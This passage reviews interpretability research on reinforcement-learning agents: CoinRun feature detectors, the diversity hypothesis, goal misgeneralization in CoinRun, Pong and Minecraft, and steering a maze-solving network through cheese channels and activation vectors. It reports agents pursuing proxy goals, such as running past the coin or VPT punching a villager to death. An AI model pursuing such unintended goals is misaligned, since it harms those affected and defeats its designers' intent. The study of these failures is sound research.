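Removing the buzzsaw feature raised the number of fatal collisions with buzzsaws from 37 to 1,276, while other failures hardly changed. General damage to the network would not have produced such a selective effect. The enemy edit is a further control because it removed a different feature from the same layer and did not change the number of buzzsaw failures.

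The last row of the table shows how an agent fares when it really cannot see buzzsaws. The researchers left the unedited network alone and made the buzzsaws invisible but still deadly. Compared with this, the edit achieved only partial blindness:

(12.76 − 0.37) / (32.20 − 0.37) = 12.39 / 31.83 ≈ 0.39

Removing the feature therefore caused about 39 percent as much harm as hiding the buzzsaws altogether. This percentage is also the feature's necessity, as Barez and colleagues define it, if the behaviour measured is the number of collisions the agent avoids by seeing buzzsaws. Hilton and colleagues briefly tried repeating the edit on what remained, but could not get beyond about 50 percent without affecting other abilities. They concluded that the agent has other ways of detecting buzzsaws. One may be the feature they labelled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform", but they did not report removing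 both features together.

A person who knew only that the network has a buzzsaw detector could have predicted which kind of failure would increase. If they had assumed it was the agent's only buzzsaw detector, they would have predicted a failure rate of about 32 percent, which is more than 19 percentage points too high. The explanation was faithful and passed a demanding test, but it left out more than half of what keeps this agent away from buzzsaws. All 10,000 levels came from the usual generator, so the test also doesn't show how well the remaining detectors would work on changes such as a buzzsaw of another colour.

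The enemy edit was less selective. Collisions with enemies moving left rose from 16 to 469, but those with enemies moving right also rose, from 12 to 97. Hilton and colleagues note that enemies can change direction, so the agent may fail to notice an approaching enemy and hit it after it has turned round. They report no statistically measurable effect on the agent's other abilities, but for right-moving enemies this is true only if such turns explain the eightfold increase. Recording each enemy's direction in the seconds before a collision would help show whether they do.

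### The diversity hypothesis

Hilton and colleagues found recognisable features mainly in the third layer. Earlier layers seemed to contain mostly memorised colour patterns, and later ones held mixtures of objects that were hard to decipher. They noticed that the level generator mainly varies the arrangement of objects, while the same few sprites and backgrounds recur and the rules of the game never change. This led them to the diversity hypothesis, which holds that a network usually develops interpretable features for one kind of thing, such as colours, objects or rules, if and only if its training varied that kind of thing enough.

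The argument for the "only if" half is that an agent that can memorise its levels doesn't need general features, and the researchers expected only general features to make sense to people. They were less sure of the "if" half. Variety can't be sufficient by itself, since detecting something irrelevant to its task doesn't help a network, however much that thing varies.

If the hypothesis is right, features would be easiest to understand where training varied a lot and hardest where it varied little. That would make it difficult to forecast how an agent behaves off-distribution, because the things that change there are the ones that stayed constant in training.

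The researchers tested the hypothesis by training agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, two agents for each number. For every agent, two of them judged whether eight features responded consistently to the same objects and whether their effect on the value estimate made sense. The figures below are averages over the two agents and, for interpretability, also over the two raters:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
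|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% |

All the agents completed more than 99 percent of their own training levels. In an agent trained on 100 levels, the value estimate climbed smoothly throughout each level, as if the network had memorised how many steps were left. This agent's features also responded to irrelevant objects in the background.

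The trend is clear, but individual ratings are noisy. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one rater judged 52.5 percent of the features interpretable and the other judged 8.75 percent. The raters did not know how many levels an agent had trained on, but could partly guess from how smooth its value estimates were. They also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, which could have biased the result. Hilton and colleagues describe the figures as primarily illustrative and the hypothesis as "highly unproven".

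The criteria also counted a feature against an agent if it connected background objects to the value estimate, because the background should not matter. But an agent that has memorised its levels may use a particular background shape to tell how far it has got. A researcher could fully understand such a feature and still have to mark it down. The ratings therefore partly measure whether the agent has overfit, which makes it less surprising that they rise with performance on new levels.

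Hilton and colleagues' attempts at feature visualization further complicate the hypothesis. This technique starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels to activate a chosen part of the network as strongly as possible. It often produces recognisable textures and shapes in networks trained on photographs, but it produced only clouds of colour for the CoinRun agent. If the hypothesis is right, more visual variety should help, so the researchers retrained the agent with randomly generated sprites, but the images did not improve. The researchers suspected that the agent could still solve the game with simple visual shortcuts, and that diversity may have to be judged by what the task requires.

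### Later evidence

In *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) examined two networks that predict CoinRun's reward from two successive screens. They were trained on about 900,000 pairs of screens from about 9,900 playthroughs. On held-out data, their mean squared errors were 0.046 and 0.038, compared with 0.92 for always guessing the average. But probes could recover the distance between the character and the coin only roughly. Even when the coin was close by, the best probe's error was 0.86, compared with 1.83 for guessing the average. Filan also edited 16 winning moves so that the character jumped up to a coin above it. The correct reward was 10, but the two networks predicted 0.15 and 0.3 on average.

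Varied levels and good test performance did not lead to a clear feature for distance, which is plainly relevant. This seems to count against the "if" half of the hypothesis, but the evidence is indirect. These networks predict rewards and do not choose actions. Filan relied on probes for distance and on feature visualization, which had also failed on Hilton and colleagues' agent, whereas Hilton and colleagues' successes were with object detectors. The layouts varied, but the way the character reaches the coin may have varied much less, in which case the hypothesis would not predict a well-formed distance feature.

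Studies of image-recognition networks offer a rough check on whether broader training data makes features easier to understand. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed people images that strongly or weakly activate one unit of a network, then asked which of two new images activates it more. When the examples were natural images, people were right about 80 percent of the time for each of the nine networks. They did no better with networks trained on 400 million images than with counterparts trained on about 1 million.

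People can score above chance on this test even when the examples reveal almost nothing about the unit. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the test for two of the networks, but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the activation range. People should then have scored 50 percent, but they scored 60.0 percent for one network and 53.6 percent for the other, apparently by ruling out the wrong answer. Colin and colleagues instead asked people to click on the place in a new image where a feature would be active, on a scale where chance was 50 and the maximum was 100. A network trained to classify labelled images scored 86. Four general-purpose networks of the same size class scored between 71 and 79.7, but they also differed from it in their training objectives, so the training data may not explain their lower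 scores.

Neither study tests what happens when an agent's environment has too little variety, because photographs are already far more varied than CoinRun screens. But the studies do weaken Hilton and colleagues' expectation that agents will become more interpretable as their environments become more diverse. Colin and colleagues found that features were easier to understand in networks whose activations were confined to small areas of the image. Coins and buzzsaws are small objects with definite positions, which may have made their detectors unusually easy to find.

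## What the CoinRun agent does when the coin is moved, and similar cases

Hilton and colleagues tested their CoinRun agents only on levels with the coin at the far right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 ordinary levels, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still got past gaps and enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

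The researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in an unfamiliar situation but uses them to pursue something other than the goal that brought reward in training. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent does nothing sensible at all. To make the distinction precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two accounts of the path τ that an agent takes:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over goals R

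p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over devices d

An agent's path can be explained by a goal it is pursuing or by a device, which is a fixed rule for reacting to whatever is in front of it. Each goal or device has a weight, η, before anyone sees the path. An agent misgeneralizes if it earns little reward and its path is more probable under the goal explanation (p_agt) than under the device explanation (p_dev). The researchers checked this on artificial paths through a small grid, where a lower −log p means a more probable path. For a path to the place where the goal used to be, −log p was 14.1 under the goal explanation and 30 under the device explanation, so the path counted as goal-directed with near certainty. For a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route, the figures were 72 and 69, and the probability of a goal was only about 0.07. Nobody can compute these probabilities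 for a game as large as CoinRun, so there the diagnosis depends on watching the agent.

### Accidental coins and varied levels

An agent that runs right will often hit a coin by accident, so the share of coins it collects can overstate how much it seeks them. In a similar experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, while a script that cycled at random between three rightward moves got it in 55.50 percent. The trained agent's better avoidance of lava and monsters could account for the difference.

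Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison by working out how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agents hit the visible coin more often than that, so it may have influenced where they went, though clearly not much.

When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, agents became much more likely to go for a moved coin, and more randomisation helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of the level learned to collect them anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze, the agents kept using location as a cue until the region containing the cheese was quite large. So it is hard to predict how much variety in training is enough.

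*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes choosing training levels by regret, the gap between the best possible reward on a level and the reward the agent gets. Ordinary training maximises average reward, so rare levels with a displaced coin carry little weight. Minimising the worst expected regret gives them much more. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the worst expected regret. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than selecting levels at random, though they did not always find the ideal policy. They can also choose only levels that the generator can produce, so someone must still design the generator to move the coin.

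### Looking for the coin inside the network

In the interface that accompanied *Understanding RL Vision*, coins usually had positive attribution, meaning they raised the agent's value estimate. The team that had moved the coin therefore ran this published model in their altered game. Like their own agents, it ran past the coin unless it happened to bump into it.

The team then repeated parts of the original analysis on levels with moved coins. The coin generally no longer had positive attribution. One feature had stood out as a coin detector in the original analysis, but now the strongest examples for several features contained coins, some of them together with buzzsaws or coloured ground. The network's response to coins seemed to depend on their surroundings, but the team considered these results somewhat inconclusive. Following the value estimate through one playthrough gave a clearer result.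 The estimate may have reacted slightly to the coin, but it rose far more when the end wall came into view.

Jacob Hilton, the lead author of the original study, agreed that the agent was trying to reach the end of the level and not the coin, but he had several objections to the analysis of the network. The published model had trained on the original CoinRun, while the altered game was based on the slightly different Procgen version, which lacks the grey squares that show the character's velocity. The model was therefore further from its training distribution than the team had realised. This could matter for the coin in particular, because the coin feature also responds to one of those squares.

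Hilton also pointed out that the team had used the altered game both to select the features and to compute their attribution. If the original coin feature still contributed a little to the value estimate, the selection procedure might have passed over it in favour of stronger features. He suggested selecting the features in the ordinary game and computing their attribution in the altered one. If the coin feature's attribution were then lower, the early layers might be responding less to a coin in an unusual place, or the later layers might be making less use of the same response. Hilton expected a mixture of both. He also warned against reading too much into a feature's strongest examples. Most of them may contain coins even if the feature gives coins only a small weight, because the coin adds just enough to push those screens to the top.

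Langosco and colleagues avoided most of these problems in a simpler test on their own agent, trained on the Procgen version. They compared its average value estimate on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Saliency maps of the value estimate highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, but the researchers cautioned that the maps could not rule out some role for the coin.

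This is good evidence about that agent, but it does not show that the published interface was wrong about Hilton's agent. The two agents had different network designs, and Hilton's had trained for ten times as many steps. The coin could well contribute to only one agent's value estimate, even though both agents run past it.

### Why the attribution gave no forecast

The most direct problem is that the attribution explained the value estimate, which does not choose actions. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable and found that their agent's value estimate peaked when the character was just to the left of it. If the policy had matched this estimate, the agent would have stopped there or come back after passing through. Instead, it kept running right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Even a complete and correct explanation of the value estimate would have led to the wrong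 prediction of the agent's behaviour. The attribution method works for any output of the network, including the policy, but Hilton and colleagues concentrated on the value function.

Attribution to the policy would not have been enough either, because the coin and the wall appeared together throughout training. Consider three invented networks, where c is 1 if a coin is visible, w is 1 if the end wall is visible, and each is otherwise 0:

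| Network | Output | Coin's attribution beside the wall | Output for a coin alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the cues | ½c + ½w | ½ | ½ |
| Needs either cue | min(1, c + w) | ½ | 1 |
| Needs both cues | max(0, c + w − 1) | ½ | 0 |

On a screen with both cues, all three networks output 1. Integrated gradients, the method that Hilton and colleagues used, assigns the coin exactly half of the credit in each network. A coin on its own has its full effect in the second network and none in the third. The attributions are correct, but they apply only to a screen on which the networks' outputs are the same.

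The third network fits some of what the researchers saw in the published model. The coin lost most of its attribution when it moved away from the wall, and in the ordinary game, the background shape that activated the coin feature was also next to a wall. That is only one frame, though, and the change of game version may explain part of the lost attribution. Computing the attribution on a screen with a lone coin would distinguish the three networks. However, anyone who thinks of this test could also let the agent play the level and watch what it does.

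The coin may attract the agent, but too weakly to change its route, as with the hypothetical agent that ran past the coin to the wall. Ordinary levels rarely show whether the coin or the end of the level attracts the agent more strongly, because the same route leads to both.

An agent can learn to pursue a cue that coincides only imperfectly with the reward. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent in mazes where it got a reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen.

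### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The game's built-in opponent follows the ball's height with a small delay. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 99.6 percent between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. An agent can therefore position its own paddle by looking at the opponent's instead of the ball.

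The researchers discovered this with an agent they had designed to be readable, called a SCoBot. It receives a list of the objects on the screen instead of pixels, and computes relations between them, such as the vertical distance between two objects. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these relations, and the researchers then convert the network into a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions. In Pong, they noticed that the tree chose moves based on the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball.

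To test this, they made the opponent invisible but left it in play. In ordinary Pong, the SCoBots had averaged 17.2 points and conventional agents that learned from pixels had averaged 16.4, while random play scores −20.7. With the opponent invisible, both kinds of agent fell to the level of random play. When the researchers removed the opponent from the SCoBot's list of objects, the resulting agents played well in both versions of the game, so agents did not need the cue to play well.

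Inspecting the SCoBot before testing it correctly suggested what would make it fail. Inspecting the pixel-based agents did not reveal their weakness, since their saliency maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested that they were playing sensibly. The idea of hiding the opponent came from inspecting a different agent trained on the same game, so it was a good guess based on the shared training environment rather than on the pixel-based network.

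Hiding the opponent also produces a screen the agent has never seen, and that unfamiliarity might cause some of the drop in performance. A second variation, LazyEnemy, avoids this problem by keeping the opponent visible but freezing it whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that changing the opponent's behaviour also lowers performance, which makes reliance on the opponent's position a more convincing explanation.

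*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes another case in which a readable policy helped. An agent was trained in a small grid world where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. Reading its decision tree was enough to detect goal misgeneralization, without designing special test levels. But both this agent and the Pong agent were built to be readable. The SCoBot's tree is especially easy to read because other software turns the screen into named objects, with positions taken from the game's memory. A convolutional network has to find the objects itself, so an explanation of its behaviour also has to cover how it finds them.

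Blüml and colleagues then tested agents on altered versions of many Atari games, most of which they had made easier. In Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and in the altered version all the cars stand still. People who had practised only the original game did better on 13 of 15 variations, while the agents mostly did worse. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the pixel-based algorithms, lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15.

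The researchers conclude that agents consistently rely on shortcuts, and that only altering the game can expose these. Their results do support the forecast that a pixel-based Atari agent will probably do badly on an altered game, even an easier one. This forecast can be made without looking inside the network, but it isn't enough to predict what the agent will do instead, and a drop in score isn't enough to identify the shortcut. An agent that fails among stationary cars may have relied on moving cars for timing, or may never have learned what to do when a car stays in its way.

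### The villager under the leaves

Minecraft is a far more varied game, in which players gather materials and build things in a three-dimensional world. The agent VPT learned first from 70,000 hours of video of people playing, then through reinforcement learning to make a diamond pickaxe. It starts an episode by walking to the nearest tree and chopping logs. Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretability in Action* that it sometimes attacks a villager, a harmless human-like character, who is wearing brown clothes and standing under green leaves.

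The researchers based this test on the knowledge that vision models often recognise objects by misleading cues, not on an analysis of VPT's network. They looked for a villager that might resemble a tree. VPT sometimes attacked villagers who were standing under leaves, but it stopped attacking when they ran away. The researchers then penned a villager in with invisible blocks and put leaves and logs above it. In roughly 30 percent of episodes, VPT punched the villager to death, which takes about 20 punches.

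Jucys and colleagues describe this as VPT mistaking the villager for a tree trunk. That is plausible, but there were real logs above the villager. In one episode they analysed closely, VPT punched the villager for several seconds and then looked up to chop the logs. It may have been responding to the combination of villager, leaves and logs, or its punches may have been directed at the logs with the villager in the way. Changing the villager's clothes, the leaves and the logs one at a time would help distinguish these explanations.

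The researchers used this episode to look for the parts of the network behind the attack. VPT contains 64 attention heads, components that gather information from the current frame and about six seconds of earlier ones. Each head has 128 outputs, for a total of 8,192. For every frame, the researchers set these outputs to zero one at a time and recorded how the probability of attacking changed. Removing an output had a meaningful effect only when the agent was uncertain, not when the probability of attacking was close to 0 or 100 percent.

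The attention heads may still play a part in confident attacks, since several outputs may carry the same information, as in the invented agent with two detectors for lava pits. But the ablations could not explain the attack when VPT was most confident, let alone predict it. Saliency maps offered a better hint, because when VPT was far from a tree, they highlighted its leaves more than its trunk. Someone who had seen this first might have thought of putting leaves above something else. However, Jucys and colleagues used the maps as an additional check on hypotheses they already had.

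The agent's output probabilities were more useful. When VPT faced a real tree, its probability of attacking was often above 99.99 percent, so the researchers blocked every attack with a probability below 99 percent. In a preliminary trial with this block, VPT left the villager alone. It also chopped a tree and made a wooden pickaxe, but then got stuck trying to dig through the grass and could no longer complete its task.

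Any forecast of VPT's behaviour also has to be a probability, because the agent draws its actions at random. In about 100 identical episodes with one villager under leaves on each side, it went left about half the time and right about half the time, though in several episodes it ran past both villagers and in one it turned round and went away. Some behaviour is much rarer. Once, after receiving enough logs to make a crafting table, VPT picked them up in its inventory, dropped them and went to look for trees. The researchers needed more than 500 further episodes to see this again.

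### Forecasting from the training history

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, predict what agents will pursue without examining their internals. They trained 298 agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained some of them on a second goal. They then gave every agent a choice between the objects in each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, some of which had colours and shapes that no agent had been trained to reach.

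The agent's choices were fairly consistent. In a model where each object has a score and the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores, scores fitted to the agent's choices predict the more popular object in 89.7 percent of pairs left out of the fit. To predict the scores from training alone, Brown and Young assume that an object's score is the sum of its features' values, and that training raises the values of the goal's features until the goal reaches a fixed score. Features that the network learns more easily get a larger share of the increase.

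Suppose the fixed score is 4, and the network learns "cross" three times as readily as "red". Training on a red cross then gives "cross" a value of 3 and "red" a value of 1. A blue cross now scores 3 and a red ring scores 1, so the agent chooses the cross over the ring with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88 percent. If the agent next trains on a red ring, the score must rise by 3 points to reach 4. If "red" and "ring" share the increase equally, "red" rises to 2.5 and "ring" to 1.5, while "cross" stays at 3. The agent would still prefer a blue cross to a blue ring, even though its latest training was on rings.

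The full model also allows training on one feature to affect the value of another. It has 57 parameters, shared by all 298 agents. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with a single stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two stages better than the alternatives they tried. A mechanistic explanation of one of these agents would be useful for prediction only if it improved on such forecasts.

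The method needs someone to list the relevant features beforehand, which for CoinRun would mean thinking of the wall as well as the coin. It also needs many similar agents to learn from. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89 percent of the time.

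## Goal representations in a maze-solving network

Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which appear as mice, were rewarded only for reaching the cheese. One was trained with the cheese always in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right of each maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, this agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner, so its goal misgeneralization is less clear-cut than the CoinRun agents'. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for the parts of the network that lead the agent to the cheese, then used those parts to send it elsewhere.

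The network has 15 convolutional layers and about 3.5 million weights. Its input shows the whole maze, and it has no memory. Mazes range from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 squares, and the mouse always starts at the bottom left. No maze contains a loop, so only one direct path connects any two squares. In many mazes, the paths to the cheese and to the corner are the same at first and then separate at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square. If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, there is no decision square, and the mouse's route does not show which of the two it is heading for.

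### Predicting the choice from the maze alone

The researchers ran the mouse once in each of 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and had the cheese outside the training region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of these, so always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4 percent of the time. To do better, they fitted a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of measurements into a probability:

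P(cheese) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = b₀ − b₁d₁ − b₂d₂ − b₃d₃

Here d₁ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner, d₂ is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and d₃ is the straight-line distance between the two. The fitted values of b₁, b₂ and b₃ are all positive, so the mouse is less likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances is larger.

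On mazes left out of the fit, the regression was right 82.4 percent of the time. Using three distances cut the error rate from 28.6 to 17.6 percent, a reduction of about 38 percent. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable because the mouse draws its actions at random.

This forecast of which goal wins uses no activations, but it requires records of the mouse's behaviour in thousands of other mazes with displaced cheese, so nobody could have made it from the training mazes alone. Once such records exist, an explanation of the network's internals has to beat 82.4 percent to have any of what Barez and colleagues call explanation utility.

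The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most. Without it, accuracy falls to 75.9 percent, while dropping either of the other distances lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. In an earlier post with the same title as the paper, Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with two mazes. The mouse makes a four-square detour to get cheese near the corner in one maze, but doesn't make even a two-square detour in the other, where the cheese is farther from the corner.

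The effect of d₃ is the least expected, since the behaviour of an agent that maximises discounted reward should depend on how many steps away the cheese is, not on its straight-line distance. The team had predicted this effect before starting the project, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. The distances are strongly correlated with one another, and in a second batch of 10,000 mazes, d₃ did not improve some of the regressions. The paper's tables also show its coefficient with opposite signs in two regressions, although the text describes the sign as stable. The evidence for d₂ is stronger because the researchers also tested it directly. When they lengthened the path to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances, the mouse became far less likely to go to the cheese.

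### Channels that track the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. Peli Grietzer, one of the researchers, looked through these channels and noticed that channel 55 had positive activations at the cheese and negative ones elsewhere. When the cheese moved, the positive patch moved with it. The team found 11 channels by eye that behaved like this.

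They then tested whether these channels influence the mouse by carrying the location of the cheese. If they do, resampling their activations from another maze should not change the mouse's behavior when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When the cheese is in different places, the mouse should act as though its own cheese were at the other maze's cheese location.

Mini and colleagues ran this resampling test on 200 mazes. The most probable action at the decision square changed in 40 percent of cases when the activations came from mazes with the cheese elsewhere, compared with 11 percent when the cheese was in the same place. This difference is good evidence that the channels carry the location of the cheese and that the policy uses it.

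If the channels carried nothing else, the second figure would be zero. In about one maze in nine, some other information in the channels, perhaps about nearby walls, changed the preferred action. It probably also accounts for some of the 40 percent. Its influence need not be strong, because the mouse may be so close to undecided at a decision square that a slight disturbance can reverse its preference.

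The 60 percent of cases without a change also do not show that the channels were irrelevant there, because the false location may have been down the same branch as the real one, or the mouse may have been going to the corner anyway.

A second test gave weaker results. The researchers measured how much resampling changed the action probabilities, averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, and did the same for 11 randomly chosen other channels:

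| Resampled channels | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect when the location of the cheese changed. But most of their effect was present even when the location stayed the same, and it was still larger than that of the other channels. Alex Turner, who supervised the project, had expected a clearer result. The team suggested that they might have picked channels that were generally influential. Averaging over all squares also gives little weight to the few junctions where changing the action changes where the mouse ends up.

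### Moving the target by hand

To steer the mouse, the researchers set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 at the position corresponding to a chosen square. The mouse often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Replacing all the channel's negative values with one uniform value had little further effect, so the steering seems to depend on the positive peak. The same edit had a similar effect in channel 88, but in channel 42 it affected the mouse only in certain parts of the maze.

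To measure how well the edit worked, Mini and colleagues took the direct path from the start to each target square and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the actions along it:

P_path = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the edited policy takes the i-th step of the path. Taking the n-th root makes long and short paths comparable. In 13 × 13 mazes without real cheese, the average over all target squares was 0.647 for the edit to channel 55. Setting one activation to +1.0 in each of the 11 channels raised it to 0.695. A stronger edit to channel 55 alone did not reach 0.695. The researchers had chosen the sizes of both edits to work as well as possible.

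These numbers are per-step probabilities and are easy to misread as success rates. If each step has a probability of 0.647, the chance of walking a ten-step path without a wrong move is 0.647¹⁰, or about 1.3 percent. At 0.695 per step, it is about 2.6 percent. The mouse can still arrive after pausing or turning back, so its chance of reaching the target may be much higher.

The average can also be high when the mouse usually fails at the one junction that matters. Suppose a path has nine corridor steps with a probability of 0.95 each and one turn with a probability of 0.05. Its score is (0.95⁹ × 0.05)^(1/10), or about 0.71, which is better than either average above. Yet the mouse would take the turn only once in 20 visits to the junction.

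Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits outside the 11 channels. This is plausible, especially since zeroing all of channel 55 reduced cheese-seeking only slightly. But a single large activation only crudely imitates the pattern that real cheese produces in these channels, which could also explain part of the gap. Copying the complete pattern for all 11 channels from a maze with cheese on the target square would help separate the two explanations.

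The edits raised the scores of target squares throughout the maze, but squares far from the path between the start and the top right corner remained harder to reach. The mouse's attraction to the corner therefore still affected where it went. The effect of maze size is less clear. Turner's impression from individual examples was that the mouse was harder to redirect in small mazes, whereas the paper reports that the path measure declines as mazes get larger.

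### Cheese and top-right vectors

The team also used activations from the network itself to steer the mouse. They ran the network twice on the same maze, once with the cheese and once without it, with the mouse at the starting square. The difference between the two sets of activations is the cheese vector:

v = A(with cheese, start) − A(without cheese, start)

A stands for all 32,768 activations in the layer that contains the 11 channels. As the mouse moves through the maze, the researchers replace A at each step with

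A′ = A + αv

Setting α to −1 subtracts the vector. At the starting square, this must give exactly the activations for the maze without cheese. Elsewhere it may not, because the activations also depend on where the mouse is. Suppose a layer has two activations, which at the start are (4, 1) with cheese and (1, 1) without, so v = (3, 0). At another square they are (5, 2) with cheese. Subtracting v gives (2, 2), but without cheese the network might have produced (1, 2) there.

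Despite this mismatch, subtracting the vector greatly reduced the probability of moving towards the cheese at the decision squares of 100 mazes. Adding random numbers of similar size instead made the policy somewhat incoherent, so the effect was not just general disruption. In many mazes, the mouse acted as though there were no cheese, although in a few it behaved differently. A vector from one maze also worked in another if the cheese was within about two squares of the same place.

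Turner (2023), in *Maze-Solving Agents*, added a second vector. Grietzer had noticed that the mouse was more strongly drawn to the top right when it could reach the extreme corner of the grid. Turner therefore opened a path to that corner and subtracted the activations for the original maze:

u = A(path to extreme corner, start) − A(original maze, start)

The paper's main text prints these two terms in the opposite order, but its illustration of the method agrees with Turner's account. The signs matter because each vector works in only one direction:

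| Vector | Added | Subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | No effect on cheese-seeking | Mouse heads for the cheese less often |
| Top-right | Mouse heads for the corner more often | No reduction in corner-seeking |

The researchers could not explain this. For the cheese vector, Grietzer suggested that the network may already detect the cheese so clearly that a stronger signal changes nothing. A response with both an upper and a lower limit could account for both asymmetries. Imagine that the later layers respond to a signal x with

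response = min(1, max(0, x))

When the cheese is visible, its signal is 1, so subtracting 1 removes the response, but adding 1 leaves it at the maximum. When a maze has no path to the extreme corner, the signal for such a path is 0, so adding 1 produces a full response and subtracting 1 has no effect. If this explanation is right, subtracting the top-right vector should have an effect in mazes that already have a path to the extreme corner. The limits can't be the same in every network, though, because adding the cheese vector increased cheese-seeking in one maze in a related network trained with cheese in the top right 6 × 6 squares.

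When the researchers subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. Turner had looked for more such vectors in January 2023 and failed, so the difference between two mazes does not always yield a useful vector. Vectors can also have unexpected effects in a new maze. A top-right vector from a small maze sent the mouse to the middle of a larger one.

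### A motive or a belief about location

Turner and colleagues considered channel 55 part of the mouse's "cheese-seeking motivation". A reader of their post asked why it wasn't the mouse's belief about where the cheese is. After all, moving the cheese should change where an agent believes the cheese is, not how much the agent wants it.

The team replied that by "motivation" they meant whatever part of the computation draws the mouse to a target that normally coincides with the cheese. Under this definition, changing the supposed location of the cheese also changes the motivation. They also replied that several channels encode the location, but each seems to trigger cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. The different effects of editing channels 55 and 42 support this.

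The first reply settles the question only by definition. The distinction would matter for an agent trained to avoid cheese. Setting an activation in channel 55 to +5.5 should drive that agent away from the chosen square if the channel encoded only a location, but would draw it there if the channel encoded attraction.

In the actual mouse, the evidence mostly suggests that the 11 channels represent the cheese's location. The mouse treats an edited square much as it treats real cheese, and it sometimes ignores either one. When the team copied the channels' activations from a maze with cheese far from the top right, the mouse often ignored the false cheese and went to the top-right corner. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. The channels may well feed different cheese-seeking computations, as the second reply proposes, but those computations would be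 in later layers.

Another reader suggested a way to find the layer where the network begins to plan the mouse's moves. Subtracting a cheese vector from the pixels would erase the cheese from the picture. The reader expected subtraction to work much the same way in later layers, as long as the network was still mainly decoding the image. Planning would then begin at the layer where subtraction stopped working this way.

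The first reader also doubted that editing beliefs would work for more capable agents. A false cheese location can steer the mouse because its response to cheese is simple. If an agent makes complicated plans, nobody could reliably choose a false belief that would lead it to perform a task such as putting the red balls in the blue basket. The team agreed and said they were mainly interested in how training shapes an agent's motivations.

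If the channels encode the cheese's location, reading them does little to help predict what the network will do, since anyone looking at the maze can already see the cheese. A forecaster needs to know when the network will go to the cheese rather than the corner. That depends on how the later layers use the channels, which Turner and colleagues said they did not yet deeply understand.

### Direction signals near the output

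*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023), a later study of the same network, found several channels in the last convolutional layer that seem to represent directions. When the activations of channel 121 add up to more than 30 in a maze like those in training, the path to the cheese almost certainly leads up. When the cheese is outside the training region, a total above 30 still makes the mouse go up about 95 percent of the time, but going up usually takes it away from the cheese.

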